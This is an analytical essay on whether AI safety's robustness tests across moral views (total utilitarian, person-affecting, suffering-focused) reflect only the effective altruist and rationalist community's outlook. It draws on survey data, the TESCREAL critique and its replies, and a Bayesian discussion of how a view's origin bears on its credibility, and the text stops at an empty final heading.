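# The charge that AI safety weighs only its own community's moral views

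## How AI safety compares rival moral views, and what critics say is wrong

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its proposals often help some people but disadvantage others. Slowing AI down, for instance, may protect future generations but make today's patients wait longer for new medicines. People in the field disagree about whose interests count and by how much, and many are unsure of their own answers. A common response is to judge each proposal by several rival moral views and favour those that look good on all of them. Critics reply that these views all come from one small community, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a proposal is right.

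Philosophers say a person faces moral uncertainty when she does not know which moral view is correct, even if she knows all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she does not know whether she may have the dinner, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. A government considering a carbon tax can be in the same position. Its ministers may foresee that the tax will make people poorer now and better off later, but not know how to weigh one against the other.

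A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it. Alice might have a credence of 0.6 that she must give the money away and 0.4 that the dinner is permissible.

Comparisons of moral views in AI safety usually include total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view. Total utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of views on which acts are right or wrong only because of the value of their outcomes. It holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so extra happy lives add value. A world of ten billion happy people is ten times as good as one with a billion equally happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. So a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy make nothing worse, because there is no one who loses anything.

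Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. The strictest form, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor describes a vast future population of whom 99% live very well and 1% suffer greatly. A total utilitarian may call that future very good, while someone with a suffering-focused view may call it a catastrophe because of the 1%. Gloor estimates that a view has to treat relieving extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating great happiness before it clearly changes what a person should work on.

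Much of this practice developed in two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The rationalist community, a network around the website LessWrong, studies reasoning and was early to worry about advanced AI. The theory of moral uncertainty also has close ties to effective altruism. MacAskill co-founded the movement, and his co-author Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, according to FHI, the Oxford institute where Ord worked. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, spread from the same communities. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), longtermists increasingly rest their case on existential risk (the risk of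 human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential), and many of them name AI as the leading source of that risk in this century.

### A robustness test in five steps

A robustness test checks whether an intervention is good according to every moral view on a list, or most of them. Whoever runs the test draws up the list, scores each intervention on each view, weights the views, and combines the scores. The sign of the combined score shows whether the intervention makes things better (positive) or worse (negative).

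The theory of moral uncertainty offers little help in choosing which moral views to compare. MacAskill and his co-authors ask what a decision-maker should do when she already has some credence in each of a set of moral theories. They leave aside which theories belong in the set and how much credence each deserves, apart from a short argument that people ought to be fairly unsure. To keep the book focused, they also set aside a long debate among Catholic theologians about what to do when Church Fathers disagree, although they credit writers from Bartolomé de Medina in 1577 to Alphonsus Liguori in 1755 with discussing similar problems. Practitioners therefore need their own rule for choosing which views to include. For people who want to cooperate across moral divides, Gloor suggests giving extra weight to value systems "endorsed prominently or endorsed by potential allies". A prominence test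 would include the large religions, but a small movement's list of potential allies could look quite different.

Scoring an intervention requires a forecast as well as a moral judgement. Two people with the same moral view will score an intervention differently, one positively and the other negatively, if one expects it to prevent a disaster and the other expects it to cause one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that if the main arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive, even if nobody's moral views change.

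Moral theories are usually weighted by credence, but writers use the word in two ways. For MacAskill and colleagues, a credence is one decision-maker's confidence in a theory. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, uses credences to represent the share of a group that backs each theory. If a researcher is 50% confident in total utilitarianism and 2% of the public accept it, the theory gets a weight of 0.5 in the first sense and 0.02 in the second.

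The strictest rule for combining the scores lets an intervention pass only if its score is positive on every view. MacAskill and his co-authors mention the intuition behind this rule, that something important counts against an option that is impermissible on every theory a person takes seriously when another option is permissible on all of them. A looser rule requires a positive score on most views. As their default, MacAskill and his co-authors defend choosing the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how strongly each view favours the act, weighted by credence in each view. Others imagine a moral parliament, in which delegates for each view negotiate and vote.

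The moral parliament also explains why a writer may analyse a view he does not fully hold. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when the world should build AI far beyond human ability, and answers only from a person-affecting stance. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, he said that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but that it might be one caucus in a moral parliament and so deserved separate study.

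The table below applies the test to three interventions. Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An international halt would stop the training of the most capable models. Worldwide monitoring of computing power would track the chips used for such training, so that authorities could detect reckless or forbidden projects. The signs are illustrative. They simplify real arguments, and each rests on disputable forecasts.

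| Intervention (illustrative signs) | Total utilitarianism | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | **+** better odds of a vast and happy future | **+** protects people alive now | **+** an AI that cares about suffering will create less of it |
| International halt to frontier training | **+** lowers existential risk; a delay costs little beside a very long future | **−** people alive now die waiting for the benefits | **?** may prevent bad futures or push AI into worse hands |
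| Worldwide monitoring of computing power | **+** catches reckless projects early | **+** the same protection with little delay | **+** curbs misuse and races |

The signs in the top row are open to argument, even though it looks like the safest of the three. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, by Matthew Barnett, questions the plus under total utilitarianism. Barnett argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but AIs that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation. If those AIs were conscious, a total utilitarian would have to count their well-being like anyone else's. He considers two replies, that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious and that they are more likely to want to create more conscious beings. He finds both weak, because aligned and unaligned systems would probably learn from much the same human data, and few humans care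 about adding conscious beings for its own sake. He tentatively concludes that alignment research is roughly neutral on total utilitarianism and clearly good on views that care about the people alive now. A reader objected that alignment at least keeps the choice open, because humans could hand over to AIs later if that proved best. Barnett answered that this helps only if one trusts humans to choose well, given their values. The plus therefore applies for a total utilitarian who expects a civilisation of unaligned AIs to contain little of value.

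Considering suffering-focused views, Gloor argues that an indifferent superintelligence could create suffering minds, as workers or simulations, whenever they served its goals even slightly. Successful alignment would prevent most of this. He worries more about alignment work that almost succeeds, since an AI that half understood the goal of making as many happy minds as possible might fill the universe with minds in bad conditions. He rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to such near misses, and strongly positive when they guard against them.

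The minus for the halt comes from a calculation about lifespans. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have on average 40 years left, or about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded in curing ageing. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so *x* can be as high as about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three. Bostrom then adds safety progress, discounting of future years and aversion to risk. In most of these versions the best delay ranges from none to a few years, and it is long only if the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. In several of his models, a pause of months or a few years is best once very capable systems exist. The minus therefore applies to a long or open-ended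 halt, and a short, late one could earn a plus on the same view. Bostrom says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding, who writes from a suffering-focused position, considers it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, whether judged by his own values or by virtually any other impartial value system. He does not oppose campaigns for a pause, but he thinks other work is more likely to reduce suffering. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, which can give grounds for such doubt. For example, development might move to less scrupulous actors, or military programmes might continue under an exemption.

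The three pluses for monitoring depend on what the monitoring body becomes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* lists misuse and conflict among the ways AI could increase suffering, and inspectors could help against both. It also lists harmful institutions and concentrated power. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction, and an inspectorate with global reach is a large part of such an apparatus. If monitoring did push the world in that direction, the pluses in all three columns could become minuses.

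### What a missing view does to the result

Under the strict rule, alignment research and monitoring pass and the halt fails, but this result depends on which moral views are on the list. With total utilitarianism alone, all three interventions pass. Adding the person-affecting view makes the halt fail. Some views also include a moral constraint, meaning a limit on what may be done to people even for a better outcome. If someone adds a view whose constraint forbids inspecting people's property and work without their consent, monitoring fails too, and only alignment research passes. Adding more views cannot make the halt pass, because the person-affecting view's minus stays in the table.

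An intervention that is positive on every moral view in a list is also positive on every view in any shorter list drawn from it. Adding views can therefore reduce the number of interventions that pass this test, but never increase it. Leaving out relevant views can make too many interventions look robust, but never too few. The same is true of interventions that look bad on every view.

Barnett's own comparison is a real example of this effect. He scores alignment research and a delay of advanced AI on total utilitarianism, on a view that values the survival of the human species for its own sake, and on a view that cares mainly about people alive now or soon. He finds the value of delay unclear on total utilitarianism and clearly positive on the species view, which he says would accept putting off a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The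 case against delay appears only on the third view, where he judges delay probably harmful if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three. He notes that his three views do not exhaust the possibilities. They include no suffering-focused view, and the invented table above omits the species view.

Critics can draw only limited conclusions from this, for two reasons. A missing view changes a strict verdict only if it differs in sign from the views already included, so a critic who names a neglected tradition must also show that the intervention is wrong, or at least not good, under that tradition. The strict rule also cannot work with an unlimited list of views. Almost any policy is wrong under some conceivable view, so a test that included them all would pass almost nothing. Someone has to decide which views are credible enough to count, and that decision is a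 form of weighting, which the rule seemed to avoid.

Under the looser rule, that an intervention should be good on most views, leaving views out can make an intervention look either better or worse than it should. The halt is good on only one of the three views, so it fails. It passes, with three out of five, if the list also includes the view that values the human species for its own sake and the view that the living owe it to their ancestors to carry on what they built.

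Listing variants of one view separately produces the same three out of five. Total utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Some say it is pleasure minus pain, others the satisfaction of preferences, and others a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. If these are entered as three separate views, the halt gets three pluses instead of one. But all three rest on the premise that extra good lives make the world better, and that premise is why a delay looks like a small loss beside a vast future. If it is false, all three lose their reason for the plus. Agreement among variants adds support only to the extent that they could have disagreed about the case at hand. Credences offer some protection that a simple count of views lacks, because a person who gives total utilitarianism 0.4 should divide that 0.4 among its variants.

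### The charge, taken apart

Critics tend to present several claims as a single complaint. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the beliefs of AI company employees are far from representative of the public, that total utilitarianism is the dominant moral theory among those guiding AI development, and that it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide the technology. It cites particular people's ties to effective altruism, such as those of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and is now a strategist at Anthropic. It also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. The ties show that the movement has members in influential posts, but not what those members believe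 or how they would weigh one view against another. The commentary grants that some AI company employees would shy away from total utilitarianism's most extreme conclusions.

At least six claims are mixed together in complaints of this sort:

1. The people who draw up the list of views are alike in background and outlook.
2. The views they favour are products of their milieu, a point that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres press by tracing the community's ideas back to earlier movements.
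3. They leave important moral views off the list.
4. When they do include a view that is not consequentialist, they distort it by turning it into a score.
5. They set the weights so that the community's own view prevails.
6. They asked nobody outside the community, although, as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue about the study of existential risk, the decisions concern everyone.

A critic can be right about who chooses the moral views and wrong about which views are left out, or the reverse. Ten philosophers from the same department could list every major moral tradition, while an assembly chosen by lot could miss one. A writer may also say openly what is omitted and why. Bostrom restricts his paper to "ordinary kinds of secular considerations" and postpones theology, aliens and simulation theory as "arcane" matters, though he considers them relevant and important. His readers know what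 is missing but cannot tell whether it would change the answer.

How much each claim matters also depends on the rule for combining views. If an intervention must be good on every view, adding one missing view can overturn the result, while the exact weights hardly matter once the list of views is fixed. If the rule is a weighted average, the weights matter a great deal, and a missing view that deserves little credence will barely change the result unless the stakes are far higher on that view than on the others.

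## What surveys show about the community and its moral views

The claim that the people who draw up the list are alike is the easiest of the six to check, because effective altruists have surveyed themselves every year or two since 2014. The results largely confirm it for effective altruists. There is much less evidence about alignment researchers, and less still about the wider workforce that now does AI safety, which includes evaluators, safety teams at AI companies and staff of government institutes. Critics often treat these three groups as one community, but they only overlap, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

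### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 68.8% were men and 75% were White, and the median age was 31. About 70% placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss's report on the previous round, found a similar political split, with 76.6% on the left and 2.9% on the right. Moss told a reader that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism, so differences in awareness may explain part of the gap.

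Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement. Rethink Priorities explains in *Demographics*, its account of the survey's sample, that effective altruists are a small, shifting population, many never take part, and there is no full count to check the sample against. Less engaged members are probably the most likely to skip the survey. That makes any single percentage uncertain, but it can hardly explain the largest gaps. For the movement to have equal numbers on the left and right, left-leaning members would have to be about fifteen times as likely to respond as right-leaning ones.

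Alignment researchers are harder to find in large numbers. In 2024, AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 of them, along with about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. It found nearly all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. To be eligible, researchers had to hold a current grant for alignment work, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

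| | Effective Altruism Survey, 2024 | AE Studio: effective altruists | AE Studio: alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | about 250 | about 125 |
| Men | 68.8% | about 2 to 1 | almost 9 to 1 |
| Age | median 31 | most over 30 | most under 30 |
| Left-leaning or progressive | 70% | about 80% | about 55% |
| Right-leaning or conservative | 4.5% | 2 people | 4 people |

The researchers are more heavily male than the effective altruists and less uniformly progressive, though conservatives are nearly absent from both groups. In free-text answers, which AE Studio summarised with a language model, some researchers described their community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders.

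Because of the recruitment method, an alignment researcher who read neither forum had little chance of taking part, so the sample probably leans towards the researchers closest to the community that critics have in mind. However, 18% of the researchers said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so the sample did include people with leading roles in the field.

AE Studio also gave both groups a questionnaire about moral values, scored on three factors. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty, respect for authority and attachment to a community's customs. Both scored high on compassion, which covers fairness and care for the vulnerable, though effective altruists scored higher than the researchers. The researchers scored higher on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing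 or dramatically slowing AI development, and when AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict which of them did, the liberty score was the most useful single input.

Effective altruists are also less longtermist than critics tend to assume. Only about a quarter of those AE Studio surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. But they guessed that more than 40% of the movement would agree, so outsiders who rely on what effective altruists say about one another could easily make the same mistake.

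A researcher from Rethink Priorities disputed this finding in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In that organisation's much larger survey, the most engaged members put AI risk and biosecurity first, while less engaged members leaned towards causes such as global poverty. The same pattern appeared among more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations. On this reading, averages hide a division in the movement over longtermism. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, whereas Rethink Priorities had asked how much of the movement's resources each should get, but AE Studio conceded that the larger survey was the better guide to action.

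Results from 2024 support the objection. Self-described highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, against 29.7% among the less engaged. Respondents again split into two groups over whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and the average answer was neutral. AE Studio found that the causes with the most funding matched what its respondents thought the movement believed better than what they believed themselves, which suggests that large funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did. Engaged members and funders have more influence over which interventions get studied, so a survey of the whole membership probably understates how longtermist the influential people are.

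### Moral theories

The best-known figure on the movement's moral views comes from the 2019 survey, which asked respondents to choose among utilitarianism, other forms of consequentialism, deontology (the family of views on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best outcome) and virtue ethics (which starts from what a person of good character would do). Rethink Charity, which ran the survey that year, reported that 80.7% chose consequentialism, most of them the utilitarian kind. *Just say no to utilitarianism*, an essay on the movement's forum, puts utilitarians alone at 70%. For the 2017 survey, another essay, *What about deontology*, reports that over half chose utilitarianism, 12% other forms of consequentialism and less than 4% deontology.

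Professional philosophers are far more evenly split. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about three in ten accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, about as many favoured deontology, and somewhat more favoured virtue ethics. No school came close to 80%, even though philosophers could favour more than one.

Philosophers are a useful comparison because they have studied the rival theories and remain divided, though they are no more typical of the public than effective altruists are, and a majority among them would not make a theory true. Someone who gave their judgement much weight would put substantial credence in deontology and virtue ethics, and would need a reason to leave either off a list of moral theories. Effective altruists might not give it much weight. In 2024, survey respondents leaned mildly against the movement deferring to mainstream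 experts on most topics.

The 2019 figure is seven years old, and the demographic reports on the 2022 and 2024 surveys cover politics but not moral theory. A researcher who worked on the 2024 survey said that more detailed information about moral views would be valuable and that a later survey might collect it. Since 2019, the movement's membership has become older and includes fewer students. The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, also led to a long internal argument about the movement's faults. It is not known whether these changes have made members less consequentialist.

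The closest later evidence is a psychology study by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*. It compared 119 self-identified effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar members of the public. The study used a scale that splits utilitarian thinking into two parts. Impartial beneficence is the principle that one should do the most good wherever the need is greatest, without favouring people who are close. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm a few people to benefit many.

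Effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence, followed by organ donors and then the public. Effective altruists also scored higher than both other groups on instrumental harm, and gave less weight than either to family loyalty, reciprocity and deference to authority. Organ donors scored highest on group loyalty. Both altruistic groups scored lower than the public on fairness, which surprised the researchers. They suspect this is because the questionnaires combine two ideas of fairness, equal shares and reward in proportion to contribution.

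The comparison with donors separates concern for strangers from willingness to sacrifice some people for others, two traits that critics often link. Donors care a great deal about strangers but are less willing than effective altruists to make such sacrifices, which moral constraints forbid. If effective altruists find these constraints less compelling than others do, they may also be quicker to leave them off a list of views to consider, or to weigh them against benefits. The study gives some support to this, but it measured average differences in agreement with statements. It does not show that most effective altruists would accept such a sacrifice in practice, and it did not measure which views they thought a decision-maker should consider.

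### Religion

The movement differs most from the rest of the world on religion. Rethink Charity found that about 86% of respondents in 2019 were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Sleegers and Moss put the 2022 figure at 79.8% and judged that it had not changed significantly. The question was left out of the 2024 survey to save space.

Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) uses almost the same category, counting people as religiously unaffiliated if they describe themselves as atheist, agnostic or "nothing in particular". Pew estimates that about a quarter of the world's population is unaffiliated, so effective altruists are more than three times as likely as people in general to be unaffiliated.

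How unusual the community's low religiosity looks depends on the comparison. In 2019, 39% of respondents lived in the United States, 16% in the United Kingdom and 7% each in Germany and Australia, and most were young and had degrees. Young graduates in those countries are less religious than people worldwide, so a study of whether the movement puts religious people off should use those graduates as the comparison. But the charge concerns decisions that would affect everyone, including billions of religious people outside the movement, so the worldwide figure is the relevant one for assessing it.

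A person's religious label is also not enough to tell what they believe about right and wrong. Pew Research Center found that many unaffiliated people hold spiritual beliefs, though at lower rates than people who identify with a religion. Conversely, 5.4% of the 2019 respondents called themselves Buddhists, up from 3.3% a year earlier, and some Buddhists' concern with suffering may be compatible with a suffering-focused view.

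Many people in the rationalist community grew up around religion. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 55% of the 180 respondents who described their family's religion chose one of the two theist answers, "lukewarm" or "committed", and about a quarter came from atheist families. Members may therefore know religious ethics fairly well and still reject it. But the survey doesn't show whether people who have left a religion describe its morality accurately or remember mainly the parts they rejected.

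### From similar people to a short list

Even if the figures above were exact, they would not show which moral theories people in the community take into account. The 2019 question asked which theory respondents identified with, which is a poor guide to how much credence they give each one. Suppose ten people each give utilitarianism a credence of 0.6 and split the other 0.4 between deontology and virtue ethics. All ten would answer "utilitarian" and the survey would show complete agreement, yet each of them would have reason to check an intervention against all three theories.

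Something like this happens in practice. MacAskill and his co-authors wrote their book for people with divided credences like these. Rethink Priorities, which surveys the movement, also built software that simulates a moral parliament to help donors who are uncertain between moral views (*Moral Parliament Tool*).

Similarity among colleagues can still shorten the list of moral views they consider, because people find it easier to dismiss a view that nobody they work with holds. A team of ten non-religious consequentialists might never discuss whether to include duties to God or to one's ancestors, because no one would raise it. Demographics may matter too. Rethink Charity found that men in the 2019 survey leaned more strongly towards consequentialism than women did. If the same holds among alignment researchers, a field with nine men for every woman would be more consequentialist than a balanced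 one. AE Studio did not ask the researchers it surveyed which moral theory they held, so this remains a guess.

An unusual community can also add views that most people would leave out. About 46% of respondents to the 2024 survey were vegetarian or vegan, a far higher share than in the general population, and many effective altruists worry about the suffering of animals and of possible conscious machines. Choosing more representative list-makers could add religious and traditional views but reduce the attention given to these interests, especially those of animals, which have no vote and no organised religion to represent them.

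A 2026 poll shows how much survey results can depend on who is asked. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, put a series of statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then to users of the Effective Altruism Forum. One statement held that, at the margin, work on AI risks of extreme suffering is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the forum's users averaged −1.2 and the panel averaged +1.2.

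The panel was far from typical of alignment researchers. Forum commenter Howie Lempel counted about five members who work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, one who focuses on astronomical suffering and at least one more who is unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted anyone would estimate that such people make up close to half of core alignment researchers. CaML accepted the point and agreed to make it clearer. The poll is weak evidence about alignment researchers in general, but it does illustrate how the choice of participants can reverse an answer about priorities. A robustness test should be less sensitive to who takes part, because it can include both priorities whichever one the group prefers, provided someone lists both.

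The forum's users disagreed most over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. One respondent who agreed with the statement cited the enormous number of animals and how few researchers take AI's risks to them seriously. One who disagreed said the subject was already overrepresented compared with what people generally believe. The two could agree on how much attention animals get now, but they differ over whether to measure it against the stakes or against public opinion. Critics who call a list unrepresentative face the same choice.

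These surveys cover little of the AI safety workforce of 2025 and 2026. AE Studio's respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but it reached them only through two forums in 2024. An engineer who moves to a company's safety team from another department, or a civil servant who joins a government institute, may have no connection with effective altruism. A larger workforce could therefore be more varied than the 2024 sample, although it could remain similar if employers keep hiring through the same fellowships, friends and forums. Evidence about effective altruists is not enough to determine which has happened.

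Even a survey of the whole workforce would not directly show whether AI safety weighs only its own community's moral views, because most people who build evaluations or review code never compare moral views in their work. A much smaller group of philosophers, funders and writers does. Anyone can read their published comparisons, such as Barnett's, and see what they leave out, without survey data on how many effective altruists are atheists.

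## Whether the origin of a moral view counts against it

Some critics object to where the community's ideas came from. The best-known version of this objection is in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who was a longtermist for many years. Many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system that could take on almost any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres argue that this goal grew out of a group of linked ideologies with roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. Readers who accept that history still have to work out what it shows about the community's moral views.

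### A history that starts with eugenics

Gebru and Torres call the group TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explains the less familiar names in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of an event with both of them. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically. Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, grew quickly in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence. Cosmists want to go further, colonising space and re-engineering the universe.

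The acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever Gebru and Torres wrote about Bostrom, they had to repeat that he was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. They needed similar lists for other people.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, divides the history of eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by encouraging people with traits they prized to have more children and stopping people they considered unfit from having any. California sterilised more than 20,000 people under such a policy. Second-wave eugenicists appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering had made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley,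 an open supporter of eugenics, popularised the word in a 1957 essay. Globaia's digest of the paper dates the movement itself to the late 1980s.

Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share more than ancestry. They point to overlapping membership, a belief that either paradise or apocalypse is coming, and great influence through rich backers such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz. They also argue that the prejudices of the first eugenicists survive in the community. As evidence they cite offensive statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist.

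Gebru and Torres infer that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, although many who work on it do not hold them. They also infer that the people who build AI want the same future as the people who warn against it. Torres told the Truthdig audience that accelerationists, who want AI sooner, and "doomers", who fear it, both imagine digital people, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a statement from the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability for present harms. Gebru and Torres would rather see systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test them against.

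The complaint about accountability does not depend on the history. A company can use talk of extinction to deflect questions about biased software whether or not a eugenicist popularised the word "transhumanism".

### The replies, and Torres's answer

James Hughes, who runs the technoprogressive Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the billionaires who like them. But they regard the bundle as a conspiracy theory because it joins philosophies that contradict one another and leaves out each one's progressive wing. They were still discussing what was wrong with the acronym in 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

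Historians give them some support. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanists' plans for world order since the interwar years, finds both socialist and liberal versions. Early socialists with transhumanist ideas included the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher-physician Alexander Bogdanov. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, names nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a root alongside eugenics. A movement with several ancestors does not automatically take its character from one of them, so Gebru and Torres need evidence that eugenics still influences this one. Their evidence is mostly statements by prominent people, which do not show how common such attitudes are among members.

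Brennan accepts part of the case in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan observes that they can have this quarrel only because they agree about so much else. Both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. The first three are factual claims, and only the fourth is plainly a moral one. People who share these assumptions could disagree bitterly about AI policy and still all leave out moral views that reject settling the stars.

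Brennan thinks Torres mistakenly treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry more about AI than about climate change, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, regardless of their views on future generations. This is plausible for the choice between AI and climate change, but less so for the speed of AI development, where two people with the same forecast can disagree about whether to halt it because only one of them counts the happiness of people who may never exist.

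In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres answered the complaint that the bundle lumps rivals together by comparing them to a family whose members quarrel viciously but share almost everything else. Torres described the bundle as a secular religion that has shaped all the major AI companies. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the framework highly polemical and said it ignored strands in the history of AI that did not fit. Torres replied that being polemical was "in the eye of the beholder".

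The comparison with a family fits the premises that Brennan lists, but it makes the bundle less useful for explaining what people do. If both Yudkowsky and Andreessen belong, we cannot predict from the label alone whether a TESCREAList wants to ban frontier AI or speed it up. The claim about the race to AGI has a similar weakness. Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, reporting on funding, and histories of eugenics. These sources can show that founders and donors held these ideas, but companies also want to make money. To separate the two motives, a historian would need to check whether AI companies whose founders never held any of the seven ideologies behave differently.

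### How an origin can matter

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a case that illustrates it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence given new evidence, owes something to Richard Price, an eighteenth-century clergyman who took an interest in it partly because he thought it proved the existence of God. Atheists can still use the theorem, because its proof does not depend on what Price hoped to do with it.

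Much of the case for a moral view is that people who think carefully find it or its premises compelling. The strength of this evidence depends on why they are convinced. If a person would have held a view whether or not it was true, her holding it is no evidence for it.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a researcher might weigh the arguments about total utilitarianism and give it a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, before she counts her own strong feeling that it is right. She thinks she would have a 90% chance of feeling this way if the view were true and a 30% chance if it were false, so the ratio is 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a credence of 0.43.

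She then notices how alike her colleagues are and concludes that anyone who read the same blogs and joined the same groups would very probably find the view compelling, whether or not it is true. Both probabilities are now 90%, so the ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 1 to 4. Her credence returns to 0.2, where it stood before she counted the feeling. It does not fall to zero, because the arguments she weighed at the start are as good as before.

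| Chance she finds the view compelling if it is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The feeling counts against the view only in the last row. For that row to apply, she would need a reason to think that her surroundings make false moral views more attractive than true ones. That is a much stronger claim than saying they make one view attractive whether or not it is true.

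Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, so "if the view were false" may not describe any possible world. She can still use the percentages to express how unsure she is about the view and about her own judgement.

The same arithmetic shows why agreement within a community can mislead. Suppose ten colleagues share her feeling, each with a ratio of 1.5. If they had reached it independently, the combined ratio would be 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58, and her credence would rise from 0.2 to 0.94. If they all took it from the same few writers, the ten feelings together would have a ratio of roughly 1.5, and her credence would rise only to 0.27.

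### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

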